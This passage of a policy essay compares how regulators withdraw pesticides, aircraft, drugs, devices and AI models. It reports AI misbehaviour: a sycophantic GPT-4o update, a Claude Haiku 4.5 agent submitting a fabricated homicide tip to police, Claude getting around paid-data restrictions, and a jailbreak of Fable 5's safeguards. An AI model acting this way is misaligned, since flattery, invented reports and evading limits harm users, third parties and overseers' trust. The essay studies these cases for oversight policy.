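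The order, published in the Federal Register (2024), relies mainly on a study of rats. DCPA disturbed the thyroid hormones of fetuses at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of the mother's body weight, but ten times that dose did not disturb the mothers' own hormones. The EPA estimated that some people who handled DCPA were absorbing up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. In humans, disturbing a fetus's thyroid hormones can impair the child's brain development. A pregnant worker might notice nothing, and people would be unlikely to connect her child's difficulties years later with a pesticide. Incident reports would therefore have been almost useless for detecting this harm, even if people were watchful.

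The EPA banned both the sale and use of DCPA, so farmers could only return the stock they already had. The manufacturer, AMVAC, had already promised to stop selling DCPA until the EPA approved new labels, but the agency could not enforce that promise, and it would not have affected farmers' existing stock.

The suspension took effect at once, but the EPA had been worried about DCPA's effects on the thyroid for years. It had demanded the study in 2013. In April 2022, the agency still did not have it and began proceedings to suspend AMVAC's registration for failing to supply the data. AMVAC delivered the study four months later. The study must already have been under way, so the threat of suspension was not the only reason it arrived, but the threat was more effective than nine years of requests. The EPA then took two more years to act on the results.

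The EPA also had to weigh what growers would lose, though the courts accept a "rough and ready balancing" in an emergency. Growers of bok choy, collards and kale had few other ways to control weeds before their crops came up, and could face significant extra costs. *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, stresses that the agency has to meet a heightened burden to use its emergency suspension power. AMVAC could have demanded a hearing after the order, but it gave up its registrations later that year.

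### Aircraft

Aviation regulators use emergency powers much more readily. Their usual tool is the airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners of a type of aircraft to inspect it, repair it or change how they fly it. In an emergency, the FAA can issue one without consulting the public first. An aircraft that does not comply is not allowed to fly, so a directive affects every aircraft of that type in use. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 by directive in 2013, and the 737 MAX by a separate emergency order.

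The FAA can also suspend an aircraft's type certificate. On 25 May 1979, an engine tore off a DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and 273 people died. The FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate twelve days later, on 6 June, and restored it on 13 July after inspections. A certificate holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which handles these appeals separately from its accident investigations. In an emergency case, the suspension normally stays in force during the appeal, but the board must rule within 60 days.

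Aviation has some advantages that other fields can't copy. The FAA knows who owns every aircraft, and a grounding is usually temporary because mechanics can often repair the defect, whereas nobody can repair a drug that failed its trial. Other fields could still copy the order of events, in which the aircraft stops flying first and the company then gets a prompt hearing that must end by a set date.

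### European approvals that expire

The European Union gives some drugs a conditional authorisation, which resembles accelerated approval but lasts only a year. The maker must apply to renew it and report on the studies it still has to complete. If the maker doesn't apply, the authorisation expires without anyone having to prove that the drug is harmful or ineffective.

Makers who do apply for renewal can keep their authorisation for much longer, because it stays valid while a timely application is pending. Translarna, a drug for a severe muscle-wasting disease, received a renewable one-year conditional authorisation in 2014. In September 2023 the European Medicines Agency's scientific committee recommended against renewing it. The maker asked for a re-examination, and the European Commission later sent the case back to the committee. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025, so the drug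 had stayed authorised for 18 months after the first negative opinion.

Expiry therefore works best against companies that have given up or, like the maker of the Grenfell cladding, don't reply. When a company contests the loss of its approval, it matters most whether the approval stays in force during the dispute.

### Recalls of medical devices

Ending an approval does little about the units people already have. For devices, recalls address those units. From October 2019 to September 2024, manufacturers carried out 3,934 device recalls in the United States, all voluntary, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96% of cases. The FDA identified it in 145 cases and formally requested a recall only once.

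The FDA has had the power to force recalls of medical devices since 1990. It can order a company to stop distributing a dangerous device and to tell hospitals to stop using it, then offer a hearing, and then order the recall. It has used this power four times, most recently in 1992. The think tank CEPR sees this as evidence that the FDA has surrendered to industry. Forced recalls could also be rare because companies take the threat seriously enough to act before the FDA orders one.

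GAO's examples give the critics some support. In November 2022 the FDA sent a warning letter to a company that was selling diagnostic devices without approval, and asked it to remove them. The company began its recall nine months later, after a formal request. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a warming blanket had burned patients and that its manufacturer had not reported the burns, but the recall did not begin until December 2024. Neither company seemed to fear an immediate order, although the FDA rated both recalls as moderate risk.

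A recall can also leave a product in use. In 2022 the maker of a silicone breathing tube responded to reports of blocked airways by telling doctors what to do if a blockage occurred. The FDA put this recall in its most serious category that September. The company did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints, including reports of brain injury and death.

When a manufacturer starts a recall, the FDA can suggest changes to its plan but can't require them. Officials told GAO that they often don't read progress reports or visit hospitals to check on recalls because they have too few staff. A federal hiring freeze in 2025 stopped the agency from filling three new recall posts. The Philips recall involved more than 15 million breathing machines, and many patients did not learn of it for years, according to CEPR.

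The FDA is slow to close recalls too. It missed its three-month target in 74% of the recalls it closed. One industry group told GAO that these delays can hurt patients, who may avoid a device whose fault the manufacturer has already fixed.

### Approvals that depend on finishing a study

The proposal that would change most for devices is in *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices*, where Dhruva, Darrow and colleagues call on Congress to make expedited approvals lapse automatically if the required studies fall behind. For example, if a company had not enrolled a set number of patients by a set date, new patients could get the device only by joining the trial.

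Companies currently have little reason to finish follow-up studies quickly. Dhruva and colleagues cite research on 28 high-risk devices approved in 2010 and 2011, which found that only 13% of the follow-up studies were complete three to five years after approval. After eight to ten years, about a third had been completed and published. The FDA had never sent a warning letter or imposed a penalty over a late device study. This may help explain what happened with Essure, a sterilisation implant that the FDA approved in 2002 after studies of 926 women. About 750,000 women received it, and thousands reported serious problems. The required studies either ended early or were never finished. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in 2018, a few months after a Netflix documentary about it.

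Dhruva and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties with letting an approval lapse because a study is late. Nobody will have shown that the device is bad, and patients may reasonably ask why the FDA approved it in the first place. Companies will usually have a plausible excuse, such as slow recruitment, and some of these excuses will be true, especially for rare diseases. Japan already requires makers of some devices to reapply with new data after a set period, so the idea is at least workable.

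A similar approach has cleared one American market. All-metal hip replacements had reached patients without the FDA's full review, and some shed metal into the blood and damaged nearby tissue. In 2016 the FDA gave manufacturers 90 days to apply for full approval or leave the market. All of them have now stopped selling these hips. The agency did not have to prove each model dangerous, because the manufacturers had to show that theirs were safe. (The order could do nothing about hips already inside patients, which only surgery can remove.)

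### Which features go with speed

| Case | What the authority had to show | Who decided | Did use have to stop before the dispute ended? | Units already supplied | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | Serious harm was likely before a hearing could finish | Health secretary | Yes, after a 90-day phase-out for most patients | Patients had 90 days to change treatment | 12 months from the advisers' recommendation to the end of general sales |
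| Makena | The confirmatory trial had failed | FDA commissioner and chief scientist | No | Not recalled | About 4 years from the trial |
| DCPA | Serious harm was likely during a hearing | EPA | Yes, at once | Use banned; returns allowed | 2 years from the study |
| DC-10 | An emergency affecting safety | FAA | Yes, at once | Grounded | 12 days from the crash |
| Translarna | The drug no longer met the conditions for renewal | European Commission | No | Countries could allow continued use | 18 months from the first negative opinion |

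These cases are too few to separate the effects of individual features, and regulators acted quickly on the DC-10 partly because a crash is hard to miss. Still, the power to stop use before the hearing removes the longest formal delay. If phenformin had gone through a procedure as long as Makena's, between 120 and 1,800 people would have died during those 30 months at the FDA's estimated rates, unless doctors had stopped prescribing it on their own.

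The FDA and the EPA have the power to suspend approvals but have hardly ever used it. The FAA uses its own power more freely, perhaps because a grounding is easier to reverse and so less embarrassing if it proves unnecessary. Other regulators might also hesitate less if suspensions were short and came with a prompt hearing.

Having a separate decision-maker seems to have less effect on how quickly a drug is withdrawn than one might expect. With both Makena and Pepaxto, the office that had approved the drug also wanted to withdraw it, so the separate decision-maker mainly protected the maker from an office that had already decided against the drug. Pepaxto shows that an independent decision need not be slow. But a separate decision-maker can't help if the approving office never proposes a withdrawal.

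Deadlines for studies could save the most time. Makena's trial took eight years to produce results, more than three times as long as the formal dispute that followed, and the EPA waited nine years for the DCPA study. Emergency powers can't shorten these waits, because no one can demonstrate an emergency until the results arrive. The 2022 law partly addresses this problem for drugs by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

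### What faster withdrawal costs

A company whose only product is suspended for months before it gets a hearing may not survive, even if it wins. Regulators also sometimes misjudge a danger, as the FDA seems to have done with the diabetes drug Avandia. A hearing can catch such mistakes because the maker often knows the data best and has the strongest motive to find the error.

Regulators can also disagree about the same evidence. In August 2022, after reviewing the results of the failed trial, the European Union approved Pepaxto (under the name Pepaxti) for a narrower group of patients. Oncopeptides asked the FDA to consider a narrower group too, but the FDA refused because the company had seen the results before it identified the patients who seemed to benefit. The FDA accepted that the withdrawal might upset people who had run out of other treatments. If the Europeans were right, some American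 patients lost a useful drug.

Regulators can reduce these losses without leaving everyone exposed until the dispute ends. Califano's restricted supply of phenformin was meant for patients who really needed it, and Dhruva and colleagues propose letting new patients get a device whose approval has lapsed if they join its trial. A fixed deadline for the hearing, like the 60 days in aviation, would limit how long a company could lose sales because of a regulator's mistake. The regulator would need enough staff to meet that deadline, and the FDA's recall office can't meet its current deadlines.

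## Withdrawing an AI system after release

An AI company can often withdraw a model even from existing users, because most customers use its models over the internet while the models stay on servers the company controls. It can switch such a hosted model off for everyone or roll it back to an earlier version. A drug regulator, by contrast, can stop sales in a day but can't collect the tablets people already have. Usually no authority has approved the AI model, so a government that wants it withdrawn has no approval to revoke and must find some other power over the company.

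### What can be withdrawn

Withdrawing a hosted model causes more disruption when other firms have built it into their products. Their software sends requests to the model and acts on the replies, so a coding assistant or a hospital's note-taking tool could stop working overnight. These firms can usually switch to a different model, but they tested their products with the old one. Sometimes a sudden change could do more harm than the model's flaw, and a short phase-out, like the one for patients on phenformin, would be safer. Individual users can resist a withdrawal too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many subscribers complained that it brought GPT-4o back within days.

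Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has downloaded them can run a private copy. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, after realising it had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the model and posted copies elsewhere. A government could ban companies from using such a model, which would keep it out of most commercial products but would hardly deter someone who wanted it for a crime.

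With open models, nearly all the protection therefore has to come before release. Yet the American framework for testing before release does not cover them, so the models that are hardest to withdraw get the least official attention. (Open weights do let outside researchers look for flaws that a developer might miss. But finding a flaw helps less when nobody can remove it from the copies in use.)

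### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

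Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of these results, and later called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The users in the trial may have liked the update partly because it was sycophantic.

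OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but the withdrawal was also easy. The company had an earlier version ready, no official had approved the update, so none had a decision to defend, and the rollback presumably cost little. A company might well be slower if the fault were profitable or the older version were much less capable.

### California's suspension of Cruise

Driverless taxis in California need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), so in this case the DMV had an approval to suspend. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

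Cruise met officials the next day. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the video it saw at that meeting ended with the first stop, and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the longer video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

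California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) bases the suspension partly on the cars, which the department judged unsafe, and partly on the company, which it said had misrepresented safety information. The second ground is useful because one crash is weak evidence about a whole fleet. But when a company withholds evidence, the regulator can't work out how dangerous the fleet is, and it is reasonable to stop the cars until it can.

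The procedure required Cruise to show that it had corrected the faults before it could get its permits back. The company could demand a hearing within 60 days, but its request would not lift the suspension. It could still test its cars with a human safety driver and collect the data it needed. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and in November it recalled the software in 950 of them. It never got the California driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

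The suspension came 22 days after the crash, which is quick compared with drug withdrawals. The department did not have the full video for the first 11 days, but it took another 11 days to act after receiving the video, which showed a car dragging a person.

### The American order of June 2026

The US government acted even faster against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company released on 9 June 2026. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June requiring it to cut off access to both models for all foreign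 nationals, including its own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, by midnight according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. R Street objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as inspectors who can track serial numbers. That is a good objection to controlling published weights, but a hosted model has a chokepoint because its developer can shut off the servers.

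The two sides disagree about the grounds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials feared the models could serve military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side through David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable.

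Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the jailbreak had uncovered only minor vulnerabilities. It then ran the same tests on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a vulnerability, Anthropic found that every other model tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the withdrawal removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model.

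On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Which changes had persuaded officials was unclear, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned business customers not to expect a simple return to normal, and those who used Fable 5 through other companies' cloud platforms had to wait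 longer.

The order shows that a government can act quickly against a product it has examined. American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the government forced the model off the market three days after the launch. But officials had never formally approved the model, so they had less of their own reputation to protect than the FAA had with the 737 MAX.

The legal basis was new and uncertain. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is plausible on its face, but notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving users access counts as exporting the model, because a user who sends a prompt receives an answer and never sees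 the model's weights or code. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, but applied it to every foreign national. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

### The EU's powers

Under the European Union's AI Act, a withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, and a recall returns it to the company, takes it out of service or disables it. A national authority that has good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority must give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. The other member states must do the same unless one of them or the European Commission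 objects within three months.

If an authority finds that a high-risk system meets all the Act's requirements but still presents a risk, it must make the company remove the risk. The Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified. This is probably the most valuable of the powers against false assurance, because it stops a company from answering evidence of harm by pointing to its CE mark. American makers of fully reviewed medical devices can use their approval in roughly that way in court.

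The Commission oversees general-purpose models and can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether authorities will use them. The power over compliant systems applies to almost no systems yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, whose requirements do not apply until December 2027.

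### Finding out about harm

Authorities can use these powers only if they hear about the harm. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Harm from a sycophantic chatbot would almost certainly fall outside it.

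An incident in July 2026 suggests that reporting deadlines address the smaller part of the delay. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

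The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October and that they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it, 81 in total. If either state's law had covered the incident, nine days would have met California's reporting deadline but missed New York's. Neither deadline could have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip.

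The police could hardly have found the problem sooner, because a false tip from an AI model looks like one from a person. Even an alert officer would have had no reason to tell Anthropic about it. A doctor who sees a rash, by contrast, at least knows which drugs the patient is taking.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other cases, including ones in which Claude got around restrictions on data that required payment. The company judged that all of them had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. It did not withdraw Haiku 4.5, which seems proportionate for a spam message, but the same ten weeks could have passed if the model had been doing something worse.

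### A trigger fixed in advance

A company or regulator can decide before release how much harm would be enough to act on. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the safety case for an AI agent predicts an average of 2 reported incidents a month, and the developer has agreed that 6 or more in a month will start a suspension. If incidents happen independently of each other, the chance of exactly k reports in a month with an average of m follows the Poisson distribution:

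P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The chance of a suspension is 1 minus the sum of the chances of each number of reports from 0 to 5.

| Situation | Average reports a month | Chance of a suspension in any month | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety case is right | 2 | 1.7% | 5 years |
| Incidents triple, and people report all of them | 6 | 55% | Just under 2 months |
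| Incidents triple, and people report half of them | 3 | 8% | 12 months |

When people report every incident, the trigger seldom suspends a system that is behaving as predicted, and it usually catches a tripling of incidents within two months. If people report only half the incidents, the monthly chance of a suspension falls to about a seventh of what it was, because six reports in a month is ordinary when the average is 6 but unusual when it is 3.

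False assurance from an official approval could lead people to report fewer incidents than the safety case assumed. Low reporting would not matter if the safety case had allowed for it with a lower threshold, but an unexpected shortfall does damage. The developer also gains a reason to make reporting difficult or to classify incidents as something else.

Lowering the threshold would catch more real problems but also cause more false alarms. If 4 reports were enough to trigger a suspension, the chance of catching the tripling when only half the cases are reported would rise to 35% a month. But a system behaving as predicted would face a suspension in 14% of months, or nearly twice a year.

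A count of failures that doesn't depend on complaints would be better. The developer of a hosted model usually has records of what the model did, so it could check a random sample every month and count the failures itself. Drug companies have no comparable records. The false police tip sat in Anthropic's logs for ten weeks, so records are useful only if somebody searches them for the right thing. Records also can't show what happened afterwards, such as whether a user acted on bad medical advice.

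Incidents involving AI may not be independent. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, and once someone posts a jailbreak online, hundreds of people may try it the same day. Several reports could come from one flaw, which the developer might be able to fix without suspending the system.

### Triggers and judgement

The best argument for triggers is that people set them before they have a decision to defend. An official who has approved a system, or a company that earns money from it, can nearly always find a reason to consider the latest incident unusual. FAA officials described the first 737 MAX crash as a "one-off". A number that the same people chose a year earlier is harder to explain away. Triggers also give customers some warning, so a hospital can arrange a fallback before it needs one.

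A withdrawal trigger set in advance can respond only to what somebody thought of measuring. In April 2025, all the numbers OpenAI was watching looked good for the GPT-4o update, but some testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong, and they were right. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches because of such judgements even when the measurements look good. The Cruise suspension depended on one crash and a missing piece of video, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing that condition down beforehand. Some harms are also bad enough that a system should be withdrawn after the first case.

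Triggers therefore work best as a minimum. Officials should be free to act before a trigger fires, and they should have to publish their reasons if they choose not to act after it does. The response can also depend on how much harm stopping the system would do. Automatically rolling back a chatbot does little harm if the previous version still works, so the threshold can be low. For a system that a hospital relies on, the same number of reports might start a review instead. With the 6-report trigger, a regulator overseeing 50 systems that were working normally would still see about ten false alarms a year.

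The June dispute shows why it matters to agree on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work they take to use, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score near zero on added ability, since other models could do the same. It might score high on ease of use, because Anthropic also described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Sacks would presumably have given it a much higher score overall. A shared scale would at least have shown where he and Anthropic disagreed, but a government shouldn't leave the scoring to the companies whose models might be withdrawn.

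### Withdrawal for political ends

A government that can switch off a model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. There were reasons to suspect this in June 2026. The Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting this in court. Rozenshtein reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

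There is also evidence that the order wasn't vindictive. The report came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and had little reason to hurt it. The government lifted the order in less than three weeks. Later in June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only target. Outsiders can't tell whether the order against Anthropic was fair or vindictive, because the government gave its reasons in a confidential letter and had no published standard to compare them with.

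*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick, describes the order as a significant new use of export controls that raises questions for the whole industry. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the order, with protection against "political favoritism". The testing framework that followed might contain such protection, but outsiders can't check because it is unpublished.

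California's order against Cruise is a better example. On the day of the suspension, the DMV named the rules it was applying, set out the facts and told the company how to get a hearing. An AI law could require the same while letting officials keep the details of a jailbreak secret. It could also require the government to treat models with the same dangerous ability alike. The June order could have been judged against that requirement, though officials would need time to test the other models. In an emergency, they should be able to stop one model before testing the others.

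A time limit might be the most useful protection against an unjustified emergency suspension. If the order ended after 30 days unless an independent board or a court renewed it, the company could survive without having to prove why officials issued it. But a dangerous model could return because the board was slow, so the board would need its own technical staff and a duty to decide before the order expired.

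Political pressure can also keep a dangerous system in use if its maker has allies in government. Time limits and hearings don't prevent this, since they only restrain officials who act. A published trigger for withdrawal helps because everyone can see when the count has passed the threshold and the system is still running.
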